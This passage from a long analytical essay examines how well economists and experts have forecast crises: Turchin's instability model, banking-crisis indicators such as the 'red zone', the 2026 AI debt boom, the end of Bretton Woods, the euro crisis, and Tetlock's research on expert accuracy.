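They inferred the Chinese crisis from the country's ageing population, not from their calculations. Those extended the last three years of each country's budget in a straight line, which gave nearly level lines for all four. They also gave their data to the AI model Claude in December 2023 and reported that its forecast overlapped with theirs. But Claude's figures give little sign of a fiscal crisis. Chinese revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP by 2050 and spending from 35% to 31%, so the deficit would shrink slightly, from 9% to 8% of GDP.

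Their objection to elite overproduction is stronger. They argue that well-educated people with high status and low pay have long existed without making politics unstable. They add that the number of graduates is rising steeply in China, so Turchin's theory should predict serious trouble there too, which means that trouble in China would not show which model is better. The United States is a more useful case, because Turchin expects continued crisis and the Oxford model predicts stability. Even there, both sides could claim success, because Zeng and colleagues see the rise of Trump as a gradual political shift and Turchin sees it as part of a breakdown.

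Lawson and Oak (2013), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, use a more abstract model based on game theory to work out when factions will accept the existing order and when they will rebel. They conclude that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, because political inequality is then greatest. Turchin's theory instead links instability to a weak state. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test their result, and checked only how much it depended on their assumptions.

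*Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017) attributes political instability to the speed at which public opinion changes. Voters react to what the government does now, but the government is still responding to what they wanted some time ago. If that delay averages between one and four years, the model becomes unstable once opinion can change within about 7 to 15 months, and politics starts to swing back and forth. Faster communication reached all the Western democracies at about the same time, so this mechanism could explain why protest rose in five countries together after 2010, which the PSI does not explain. But the model produces regular swings rather than irregular outbreaks of unrest, and nobody used it to make a forecast in 2010.

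## Can banking crises be predicted from credit and asset prices?

Turchin had no yearly counts of American elites, so he had to calculate their number from wages. Economists who study banking crises have better data because they focus on pressure from debt, which banks have recorded for well over a century. A banking crisis is a period when much of a country's banking system suffers heavy losses or runs at the same time. Such crises have happened often enough for researchers to look for common warning signs, and the crash of 2008 severely tested those signs.

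### How stability breeds fragile borrowing

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of calm make a financial system dangerous. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers into three groups. Hedge borrowers can pay the interest and principal out of their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but need a new loan whenever an old one falls due. Ponzi borrowers can't even pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell assets.

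Three landlords who each earn $60,000 a year after costs and borrow at 5% can illustrate Minsky's three types of borrower. The first owes $500,000 and can pay $25,000 in interest and $25,000 in principal from the rent, which makes him a hedge borrower. The second, a speculative borrower, owes $1 million and can pay the $50,000 interest but has far too little left to repay the loan. The third owes $1.3 million and is a Ponzi borrower, because the $65,000 interest exceeds his income. If the rate rises to 7%, the second landlord's interest rises to $70,000, and he becomes a Ponzi borrower even though his debt hasn't grown. Minsky expected this to happen when a central bank fought inflation in an economy full of speculative borrowers. Many of them would have to sell assets at the same time, and the prices of those assets would collapse.

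In prosperous times, borrowers move towards the riskier groups, even if nobody is foolish or dishonest. When few loans go bad, careful lenders lose business to bold ones, and lenders and borrowers both conclude that they have been too cautious. Banks also make money by inventing new kinds of lending.

In Minsky's simplest model, total profits equal total investment, because one firm's spending on buildings and machines is another firm's revenue. Businesses can therefore repay old debts only while other businesses keep investing. If investment falls, trouble spreads even to some hedge borrowers, who can no longer pay their debts.

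Minsky's theory gives no date for a crash. He wrote of "a protracted period of good times" but did not say how long it would last, or what share of speculative and Ponzi borrowers would make a crash likely. He also thought that government spending and rescues had made a repeat of the early 1930s much less likely. He predicted only a direction of change, and other economists had to turn that into something measurable.

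### The search for warning signs

One of the most influential attempts, Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart's *The Twin Crises* (1999), examined 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Kaminsky and Reinhart set a threshold for each of 16 monthly indicators and counted a warning whenever an indicator crossed it. They judged each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months in which it gave a warning divided by the share of months near a crisis in which it did. An indicator that gives warnings in 10% of calm months and 40% of months near a crisis has a ratio of 0.25, while a ratio of 1 means the indicator is useless.

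Kaminsky and Reinhart found that crises tended to come as an economy entered a recession, after a long boom fed by credit and foreign money. Banking problems usually came before the currency crisis, and governments had often deregulated finance a few years earlier. The study was a lenient test of forecasting because Kaminsky and Reinhart chose the thresholds using the same crises that they then tried to predict. They also counted a warning of a banking crisis as correct if it came up to a year after the crisis had begun, reasoning that such crises take time to peak.

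Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, measured how much debt had accumulated instead of how fast it had grown in the latest year. Their 2002 paper, *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, compared each country's ratio of credit to GDP with its trend, calculated only from data available at the time. In 34 countries from 1960 to 1999, the ratio was more than four percentage points above trend before almost 80% of crises, but also in about 18% of other years. When they also required asset prices to be far above trend, they missed more crises but had many fewer false alarms.

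Because rich countries had had so few recent crises, Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, assembled data on 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. They estimated each year's risk of a crisis from the inflation-adjusted growth of bank lending over the previous five years. The risk averaged just under 4% a year, and was 2.8 percentage points higher when lending had grown one standard deviation faster than average (about seven percentage points a year). Growth in the money supply, which central banks had watched more closely, predicted crises less well.

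In an out-of-sample test on later years, the model assigned a higher risk to a year before a crisis than to a randomly chosen calm year about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Credit growth therefore helps predict crises, but a government that relied on it alone would make many mistakes.

### Who warned of 2008

In 2007 and 2008, losses on American mortgages spread to banks in the United States and Europe. The banks stopped trusting one another, and governments had to rescue them. Several economists had warned of something similar, for quite different reasons.

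*Whither monetary and financial stability* (Borio and White, 2004), first presented to central bankers in August 2003, attributed financial instability to a side effect of success against inflation. Central banks raise interest rates when consumer prices rise. If consumer prices are calm, rates can stay low while credit and house prices climb, and nobody warns of the danger until the boom ends. Little of this proved wrong, partly because Borio and White did not say which country would suffer or when. In 2009, Borio and Mathias Drehmann tested a version of the BIS indicators against the crisis and found an important gap. German and Swiss banks had lost heavily on American assets, although neither country had had a great credit boom at home.

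Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the same annual meeting in 2005. He argued that bonuses for high returns tempted fund managers to take risks that pay well in most years but ruin the investor in a bad one, such as selling insurance against disasters. The insurer AIG was doing this with mortgage securities. Rajan also warned that banks might stop lending to one another, as they did two years later. But he said little about American mortgages, and he emphasised investment managers more than the banks, which had kept much of the risk they seemed to have sold. He also described a catastrophe as unlikely, though more likely than before.

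The British economist Wynne Godley started from an accounting rule. One person's spending is another's income, so the financial balances of a country's private sector, its government and the foreigners who trade with it must add up to zero:

private balance + government balance + foreign balance = 0

Godley warned in 1999 that American households and firms could not keep borrowing to spend more than they earned, and he repeated the warning in 2006 and 2007. In 2006 foreigners earned more from the United States than they spent there, by about 6% of American GDP, and American governments borrowed about 2%, so the private sector must have been spending about 4% of GDP more than its income. Godley was right that a slowdown in borrowing would bring a deep slump. But his first warning was years early, as households borrowed even more after a mild recession in 2001. His model also had no detailed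 banking sector, and he expected long stagnation rather than a banking panic.

Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an IMF audience in September 2006 that a housing bust would lead to mortgage defaults, losses for banks around the world and a recession. He expected the recession in 2007, and it began that December. This was a very good forecast. In 2005, however, he and Brad Setser had warned that foreign central banks might soon stop lending to the United States, which would send the dollar down and interest rates up. When the crisis came, the dollar rose and the government's borrowing costs fell, because frightened investors bought dollars and American government bonds.

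### Were the successful forecasters skilled or lucky?

In 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer published *No One Saw This Coming* to refute the excuse in its title. He looked for people who had publicly predicted a recession caused by housing and debt, explained their reasoning and given some idea of the timing. He found twelve, including Godley, Roubini, the housing economist Robert Shiller, the Australian Steve Keen and the investor Peter Schiff. Many of them tracked debt and the flow of money between households, firms and banks, which most official forecasting models left out. Bezemer concluded that this accounting had helped them foresee the crisis.

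The review includes only people who had been right, so it leaves out anyone who followed the same debts and predicted a crash in 2003, or in a country that escaped one. It also pays little attention to the twelve forecasters' other predictions. Keen thought that Australian house prices would fall by about 40%, but they fell slightly and recovered. Australian households had debts as alarming as American ones, so the same reasoning that had succeeded elsewhere failed in Australia.

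The British writer Fred Harrison, another of the twelve, used a supposed 18-year cycle in land prices to forecast, as early as 1997, a crisis at the end of the 2000s. The cycle puts the next peak at about 2026, so his method now faces another test. Bezemer's criteria also left out Rajan, Borio and White, whose warnings were vaguer about timing but described parts of the mechanism better than those of some forecasters he included.

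A weaker version of Bezemer's central point still holds. The twelve show that people could reach the right conclusion from data available before the crash, so the crisis was not unimaginable.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested whether conditions before the 2008 crisis explained which countries suffered most. They collected more than 60 possible causes for 107 countries, including credit growth, house prices, trade deficits and bank regulation, and judged the damage by changes in output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. Hardly any of the possible causes explained the differences between countries. Rose and Spiegel pointed out that a warning system has to predict when a crisis will come as well as where, which should be harder than explaining afterwards where it struck.

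Their result seriously undermines simple checklists of risk factors, but it undermines the research on credit booms less than it seems to. They measured how much each country suffered, whether or not its own banks were in crisis. Ireland suffered from its own property boom, but Japan suffered because its customers stopped buying cars and machinery. Domestic indicators can't predict damage like Japan's, just as they couldn't predict the losses of Swiss banks. The choice of period also mattered. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos followed the crisis into 2009 and found that countries with large foreign reserves had suffered less.

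### The red zone

The clearest evidence for Minsky's side came later, in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022). Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues looked for booms in which debt and asset prices rose together. They reasoned that this combination means lenders have become more willing to lend, whereas rising debt alone might only mean that firms have good projects to finance.

A country's business sector is in their "red zone" when two conditions hold:

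- Business debt has risen over three years, relative to GDP, by more than in 80% of the observations in their data.
- Share prices have risen over the same three years, after inflation, by more than in two-thirds of the observations.

The household version uses household debt and house prices. As Greenwood (2024) describes the data, they cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016.

| Situation | Chance of a crisis within three years | Warnings that were false alarms |
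|---|---|---|
| Normal times | about 7% | – |
| Either sector in the red zone | about 40% | about 60% |
| Both sectors in the red zone | about two in three | about one in three |

For either sector alone, a 40% chance of a crisis within three years is equivalent to about 16% a year if the risk is constant. Greenwood and colleagues argue from these results that crises are not "bolts from the sky" and that governments should restrain credit booms. About a third of the crises came without a red zone in the three years before, so a government that watched only this indicator would have missed them.

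As with the Task Force's warnings, some of the false alarms were probably just early, and others may have been correct warnings that governments acted on in time. But the results may also overstate the red zone's predictive power, because the researchers chose their cut-offs after the crises had happened. They partly addressed this by repeating the exercise with cut-offs based only on earlier data, and the red zone still had predictive power. However, they already knew to examine credit and asset prices from the work of Borio, Lowe, Schularick and Taylor, whose findings came from many of the same crises.

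### Why banks are easier to forecast than governments

The Task Force's riskiest tenth of countries had an 11% chance of instability in a year, which compounds to about 30% over three years. The red zone does better, with a 40% chance of a crisis over three years, though perhaps by less than one would expect given how much better the financial data are.

Economists can measure debt as a share of output, and the ratio means roughly the same thing in Sweden and Thailand. Nobody has a comparable unit for factionalism or the loyalty of an army. Debt is also part of how a banking crisis happens, because a bank fails when its borrowers can't pay or its depositors want their money back. The infant mortality rate used by the Task Force, by contrast, is a sign of weak government but does not bring a government down.

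Banking crises are also easier to observe than the collapse of a regime, which has no share price to track. Historians have often listed banking crises from written accounts, and they may be quicker to see a crisis where they know a boom came first. Greenwood and colleagues relied mainly on a list by Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong that also used falls in bank share prices, and they checked their results against two older lists.

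The crises of 2008 hit many countries in the data at once, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated crises would. Regulators also change the rules after crashes, so a level of debt that was dangerous in 1930, before most countries insured bank deposits, may be less dangerous today. But deposit insurance may also lead banks to take more risk.

### The indicators in 2026

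In the United States, the red-zone indicator would probably give no warning at the end of 2026. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November stability report, says household debt is falling relative to GDP and is below its historical median. House prices are growing slowly. Business debt is still in the upper quarter of its historical range, but it too is gradually falling relative to GDP, and the indicator depends on growth rather than level. Only share prices look like those of a boom. Because of them, the country isn't quite in the "normal times" to which the 7% applies, but the risk should be much closer to 7% than to 40%.

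These totals don't show the boom in borrowing for advanced computing. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives figures from the same report. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6% to about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. Seven large technology firms have also made commitments of more than $3 trillion that do not count as debt on their balance sheets. These include leases on data centres that have not opened, contracts to pay for computing whether or not the firm uses it, and guarantees of chips' future value.

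That is roughly a tenth of a year's American output, enough to change the indicator's reading if it all counted as new business debt. The Federal Reserve warns that the commitments are not directly comparable with debt, because many payments are years away and some guarantees may never cost anything, so not all of the total should count. But an indicator designed for ordinary loans could miss part of a boom financed this way, much as official figures before 2008 gave a poor picture of the risks banks had moved into separate companies.

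The European Central Bank (ECB) draws that comparison itself. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the similarities that ECB economists listed. One is off-balance-sheet debt. For example, an investment firm owns most of Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, so the full debt stays off Meta's books, although lenders rely on Meta's promised payments. The economists also described loans that will outlast the equipment they pay for, and credit ratings that investors may not trust.

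Another resemblance relates to Minsky's point about profits. Chipmakers often finance their customers' purchases, and those customers then report growing businesses. The chipmakers' revenue is real, but part of it depends on their willingness to keep lending to and investing in their customers. If they stopped, their sales would fall just as the customers' debts came due. In Minsky's terms, the largest technology companies are mostly hedge borrowers, because they earn enough to pay for much of their investment. A small developer that has borrowed against a single lease is in a weaker, more speculative position, since it may need a new loan when the lease ends and the chips are obsolete.

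There are good reasons to doubt that the AI boom will end in a banking crisis like that of 2008. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judges that euro-area banks have plenty of capital and would not suffer materially from a fall in AI-related assets alone, though they could lose money through their links with investment funds and other lenders. American banks are more exposed. The largest have close to $1 trillion tied up in technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities, according to the Federal Reserve. The collapse of technology shares after 2000 destroyed trillions of dollars of wealth but caused no general banking crisis, because shareholders bore most of the losses. The growing role of debt makes the present boom less like the one that ended in 2000, but life insurers, bond funds and private lenders, rather than banks, hold many of the riskiest loans.

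Officials are more worried than they were before the last crisis. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the problems in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. In the autumn of 2026, 87% of 23 financial professionals surveyed by the Federal Reserve named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (潇湘, 2026) reports that almost everyone at the central bank's October meeting discussed the danger that AI investments would disappoint.

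This is weaker evidence of a coming crisis than it may seem. The survey's respondents named the risks they had in mind but didn't say how likely they thought them, and the 87% was only 20 of 23 people. Officials also have more reason to issue warnings now, because the public blamed their predecessors for saying too little. None of the warnings gives a probability or a date, so they can't be scored the way the red zone can.

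The ECB made one claim that future data could test, which is that even if AI transforms the economy, the credit boom will very probably leave too much capacity and cause losses for investors. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways lost money in this way, on lines that remained useful for generations. If the same happens with data centres, the ECB's warning about investors will have been correct, but there will be a banking crisis only if large losses reach the banks.

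## Did economists foresee the end of Bretton Woods and the fate of the euro?

In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin argued that the world's system of fixed exchange rates would be at risk once foreigners held more dollars than the United States could redeem in gold. Unlike Minsky's prediction of collapse, Triffin's included a measurable danger point. The United States stopped redeeming dollars for gold in 1971. In the 1990s many American economists expected trouble from the design of the euro, Europe's planned single currency, and serious trouble came in 2010. But the euro survived, and grew from 11 member countries when it began to 21 in 2026.

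### Gold at $35 an ounce

The fixed exchange rates came from a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. Each member country set the value of its currency in dollars, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce. If investors wanted more West German marks, West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had to sell marks for dollars to hold the exchange rate. It could keep those dollars as reserves or exchange them for American gold. The system began operating fully at the end of 1958, when western European countries made their currencies convertible for trade.

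Triffin reasoned that central banks would need more reserves as trade and the supply of money grew. New gold could not meet the need, because other prices had risen and the official price of $35 an ounce no longer encouraged much mining. He was right about the shortage of new gold. Garber (1993), in *The Collapse of the Bretton Woods Fixed Exchange Rate System*, reports that the world's official gold stock rose only from $40.6 billion in March 1961 to $41.6 billion at the end of 1967.

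Dollars had to make up the difference, which created the Triffin dilemma. If the United States stopped sending dollars abroad, a shortage of reserves would push down prices and output around the world. If it kept sending them, foreign claims would eventually exceed American gold, and central banks would hurry to convert their dollars before the gold ran out. Triffin expected the United States to defend its gold by raising interest rates, which would cause a global depression like the one in the 1930s. He proposed an international reserve currency that did not depend on any one country.

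| End of year | US gold | Dollars held by foreign governments and central banks | Claims per dollar of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $17.8 billion | about $11 billion | 0.6 |
| 1966 | $13.2 billion | over $14 billion | 1.1 |
| 1970 | $11.1 billion | about $24 billion | 2.2 |
| 1971 | $10.2 billion | about $51 billion | 5.0 |

Foreign official claims overtook the US gold stock in 1964. *Triffin* (Bordo and McCauley, 2017) moves the date back to 1962 by adding the dollars that central banks kept in banks outside the United States. Both comparisons overstate the gold available to foreigners, because US law reserved most of it to back the domestic currency. According to the IMF's *Money Matters*, only $3.2 billion was available to foreigners in 1966. Congress abolished the reserve requirement in March 1968.

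### From Triffin's warning to Nixon's announcement

American officials took the warning seriously. In December 1960 President-elect John F. Kennedy mentioned "Bob Triffin's thinking" to Robert Roosa, whom he had just chosen to run monetary affairs at the Treasury. Bordo and McCauley count seven defences that followed. For example, eight countries pooled gold to hold down its market price in London, and the Treasury offered allies bonds in their own currencies so they would not ask for gold. Central banks also arranged to lend one another currency in emergencies.

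France bought $2.8 billion of American gold between 1962 and 1966. West Germany chose not to buy any, and the Bundesbank's president confirmed this in a 1967 letter to the Federal Reserve. After Britain devalued the pound that November, private buyers bought $3 billion of gold from the gold pool in about four months, including $400 million on 14 March 1968. The pool's members then stopped supplying the market. Central banks could still ask the United States for gold, but it pressed them not to.

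The last run was on the dollar itself. On 5 May 1971, the Bundesbank bought a billion dollars in the first 40 minutes of trading, then gave up defending the fixed rate (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026, *I Don't Want Your Dollars*). In early August, Britain and France were planning to exchange dollars for gold, and on 15 August President Richard Nixon suspended conversion. The remaining fixed rates between the major currencies had ended by March 1973.

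### Triffin's mechanism or American inflation?

Garber calls the end of Bretton Woods one of the most accurately predicted of major economic events. Triffin foresaw that dollar claims would outgrow the US gold stock and that the United States would be unable to keep its promise to convert dollars into gold. But he expected deflation and depression, and inflation followed instead. The system also lasted at least seven years past his danger point. He admitted in 1978 that he had been "totally wrong" about how many dollars foreign central banks would accept.

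Bordo (2017), in *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System; 1958 to 1971*, instead puts much of the blame on inflationary American policy after 1965, when the Federal Reserve let prices rise while the government paid for the Vietnam War and President Lyndon Johnson's social programmes. More dollars flowed abroad, and foreign central banks had to create their own money to buy them. West German inflation rose from 1.8% in 1969 to 5.3% in 1971. The Bundesbank could stop importing inflation only by letting the mark rise.

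Goldstein and Neumeyer go further and argue that gold hardly mattered after 1968. In their model, a fixed rate ends when foreign central banks hold as many dollars as they are willing to, however much gold the United States has left. Their argument is also structural, but the weakness is different: countries can't have fixed exchange rates, free movement of capital and separate monetary policies all at once.

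The explanations disagree about what would have happened if the United States had kept prices stable. Triffin's reasoning implies that the run would have happened anyway. Bordo and McCauley think the system could have turned peacefully into one based on the dollar alone, and they compare it with the gold standard before 1914, when many countries held British pounds as reserves. In 1900 Britain's gold position was no better than America's after the Second World War, yet the pound's link to gold survived until 1914. Investors trusted the Bank of England to defend that link even if it meant higher unemployment, perhaps because many of the workers who would suffer could not vote.

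The British case shows that claims can outgrow the gold without causing a run. But France began converting its dollars in 1962, three years before American inflation took off, which fits Triffin's account better. A simulation by Bordo and the economist Barry Eichengreen suggests that low American inflation after 1965 might have kept the system going for about another decade. Triffin probably identified a real weakness, which left the system dependent on foreign governments' willingness to hold dollars, and American inflation made them less willing.

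Triffin's reputation has since lent support to claims he never made. Bossone's *Not Triffin, not Miran* discusses one such claim, made by Stephen Miran, a former chair of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, that foreign demand for dollar reserves forces the United States to run persistent current account deficits. But the United States ran a current account surplus every year from 1960 to 1970, while foreign dollar reserves were growing.

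### Why American economists doubted the euro

A country with its own currency can respond to a slump by cutting interest rates and letting the currency fall, which makes its exports cheaper. Members of a monetary union give this up. Economists use the theory of optimum currency areas to judge whether anything else can make up for this loss. Workers might move to where the jobs are, wages might adjust, or a shared budget might send money to the regions in trouble.

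Feldstein (2009), in *Reflections on Americans' Views of the Euro Ex Ante*, compared Europe with the United States on labor mobility, wage flexibility and fiscal transfers. When New England lost its shoe industry, its population fell relative to the rest of the country. A Spaniard who looks for work in Germany usually has to learn a new language. American wages also adjust more easily than European ones. The US federal government offsets about a third of any local fall in income by collecting less tax and paying more in unemployment benefits. The euro's members had no common budget that could do this.

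Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, set out the likely consequences of the euro in 1997, in *EMU and International Conflict*. He expected countries with high unemployment to resent an interest rate set for all of Europe, and other members to resent those countries' deficits. He saw a strong risk of higher inflation, because countries less worried about it than Germany would have equal votes at the European Central Bank. He thought the most likely result was large transfers from the European Union to members in recession. He also expected some countries to want to leave, but the treaty gave them no legitimate way out. He called war "too real a possibility to ignore".

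In January 2009 Feldstein reviewed these warnings at a conference session on the euro's first ten years. He pointed out that he had never predicted an inevitable collapse or a war. He added that the decade had not been a hard test, since the euro had not faced a serious downturn, and that one or more countries might now withdraw.

Jonung and Drea's *The euro* (2008), a paper for the same session, surveyed about 190 publications by American economists from 1989 to 2002. Most university economists were sceptical and relied on optimum currency area theory, while Federal Reserve economists were more pragmatic. The published version, *It Can't Happen, It's a Bad Idea, It Won't Last* (2010), takes its title from a remark by the economist Rudiger Dornbusch. Jonung and Drea concluded that the euro had so far "gone much better" than many Americans had predicted. That was true, but most of that period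 had been calm, and the sceptics' argument was about slumps. Within months Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford.

### The crisis of 2010 to 2012

In late 2009 a new Greek government revealed that its deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Investors demanded higher interest from Greece, and later from Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. The euro's founders had worried about a case like Greece. Frankel, in *The Euro Crisis*, recalls that they concentrated on fiscal moral hazard, the danger that governments will borrow too much because they expect others to rescue them. But before the financial crisis, Spain and Ireland owed much less than Germany relative to output.

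The single interest rate had harmed those two countries during the boom. From mid-2003 to late 2005, the European Central Bank's main rate was 2%, while inflation was about 3% in Spain and below 2% in Germany. After inflation, borrowing in Spain cost almost nothing, and the cheap loans fed a housing boom that later crippled many of its banks.

Euro members also owed money in a currency they could not create, a danger that optimum currency area theory largely leaves out. Suppose a government's debt equals a year of national output. At 3% interest it pays 3% of output a year, which it may be able to afford. At 7% it will eventually pay 7% and may have to default. Fear of default can therefore raise interest rates enough to cause a default. Fear that a country will leave the euro has the same effect, because lenders expect repayment in a weaker currency.

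By 2012 many forecasters expected Greece to leave the euro. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in May that it would very possibly do so the next month. In late July Citigroup's economists put the chance of an exit within 12 to 18 months at about 90%. Greece stayed, so Citigroup's forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

European governments had meanwhile changed the union. In 2010 they created a temporary fund that could lend €440 billion to members in trouble, and in October 2012 they opened a permanent one that could lend €500 billion. On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank offered to buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds from countries that accepted the rescue fund's conditions. Spain's ten-year borrowing rate fell from over 7.5% in July 2012 to about 4% by the end of 2013, although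 the bank had not bought any bonds under the new programme.

Greece again came close to leaving in 2015, when its voters rejected the lenders' terms and its banks closed for three weeks, but its government then accepted another loan. As of December 2026, no country has left the euro. It began with eleven members, and Bulgaria became the 21st in January.

Feldstein's central warning was a good one. In 2013 unemployment was about 27% in Greece and 26% in Spain, but only about 5% in Germany, and Greek and German politicians blamed each other much as he had expected. National Review noted during the crisis that many people had dismissed his article as alarmist. He was wrong about inflation, which averaged about 2% in the euro's first decade, and there has been no war between members. Most of the help for countries in trouble came as loans until the European Union began paying large recovery grants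 in 2021.

### When a warning changes the outcome

The rescue funds, and common supervision of large banks from 2014, filled gaps in the euro's original design. Defenders of the sceptics are therefore partly right to say that the sceptics were correct about the union of 1999 and that European leaders saved it by building a different one. But other weaknesses remain. Europeans still move between countries much less than Americans move between states, and the European Union's regular budget is only about 1% of output. If those weaknesses were fatal, a promise to buy bonds should not have been enough to save the euro. The record supports the claim that they make slumps worse, but not that they make break-up inevitable.

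The euro's defenders also had an advantage over those of Bretton Woods, because the European Central Bank can create as many euros as it likes, while the United States could not create gold. Investors therefore had no reason to sell their bonds before the bank ran out of money. The United States could have doubled the official gold price to $70 an ounce, and with it the dollar value of its stock, but officials did not want to enrich the main producers, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Forecasters could have asked in advance whether the defenders could create more of whatever investors feared would run out, and whether they would be willing to.

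Jonung and Drea thought American economists were pessimistic about the euro partly because they saw it as a political project. Hanke replied in *Reflections on Currency Reform and the Euro* that the Americans had seen it correctly. Feldstein treated the political motive as a reason to distrust the economic case, but it was also a reason to expect a rescue, because leaders who had created the currency to unite Europe would pay a great deal to keep it.

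The evidence that a warning changed policy is stronger for Triffin than for Feldstein. Triffin wrote in 1978 that the American defences had postponed the end of Bretton Woods for much longer than he would have expected. European leaders adopted the euro despite Feldstein's article, and created a rescue fund only when Greece was running out of money. Draghi was responding to investors, whose fear of a break-up was raising borrowing costs.

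A warning can also hasten what it predicts. Triffin's argument suited President Charles de Gaulle, who resented the dollar's privileges, and France took most of the gold. In 2012 a forecast of a 90% chance of Greek exit gave depositors a reason to move their money out of Greek banks and the European Central Bank a reason to act. Withdrawals would make exit more likely and action by the bank would make it less likely, but we can't tell from a single outcome how strong each effect was.

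Forecasters can partly solve this problem by giving separate odds for each response. In early 2012, for example, a forecaster might have given Greece a 70% chance of leaving the euro within 18 months if the European Central Bank did not promise to buy bonds, and a 15% chance if it did. After the bank made that promise, only the second forecast could be scored. Greece stayed, so that forecast would have received a good Brier score of about 0.02. The 70% forecast could never be tested, so the forecaster could have exaggerated it without hurting their score.

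## How accurate are experts ten to twenty-five years ahead?

The records of famous forecasters such as Triffin and Feldstein are a poor guide to how well experts usually forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began trying to measure experts' accuracy directly in the mid-1980s, when American liberals and conservatives were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's. Tetlock recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that both could still explain afterwards why events had proved them right.

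Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Most of the questions covered the next one to five years. In a typical question, according to Jason Collins's summary of the book, experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

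Gardner and Tetlock's essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Experts were also overconfident, since things they were 85% sure of happened only about 65% or 70% of the time.

### Attachment to one theory

Politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed two names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to many subjects and often call things certain or impossible. "Foxes" combine several ideas, look for evidence against their own views and express more doubt. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists their scores on a scale where higher is better:

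| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Giving every event its average frequency in the period | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.070 |

Experts who rely on a single big theory, whom Tetlock calls "hedgehogs", did especially badly on long-term forecasts, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave. LeCompte notes in a review of Tetlock's book that they also predicted change too often. Both findings are reasons to doubt forecasts that use a single theory to predict a collapse decades ahead.

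But simple methods don't always forecast badly. Extrapolating each case's recent trend uses very little information, yet it scored better than the foxes. The hedgehogs may have scored poorly in large part because they were too confident. Suppose a theory picks the right outcome 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives each of its picks a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21, while one who gives each pick a 95% chance can expect 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

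According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs by arguing that nobody does well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock studied, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as what a large stimulus would do to output. Feldstein's warning about slumps in a monetary union is a plausible example. Tetlock rarely asked conditional questions, so his study neither supports nor refutes this defence.

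Popular accounts have made the results sound worse than they were. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who concluded that experts are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". The New Atlantis quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman making the same claim in a bestseller. That claim was true of the hedgehogs but not of the average expert. Jason Collins adds that other people forecast even worse than the experts. Some readers also took Tetlock's book as proof that forecasting is hopeless beyond about five years, although it presented no data on that question.

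### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Tetlock also asked small groups of experts, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, to forecast much further ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, because the 25-year forecasts could not all be scored until 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a breakaway from Canada or a new border between Russia and Ukraine.

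The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. In five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%), the country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years. These five involved only three countries, because both groups judged Pakistan and North Korea, while only the first judged India. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) ended in a change, including the division of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

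The study counted people as specialists if they said that the subject was a large part of their work. There were four specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997, when there were also nine specialists on borders. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Others | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
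| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
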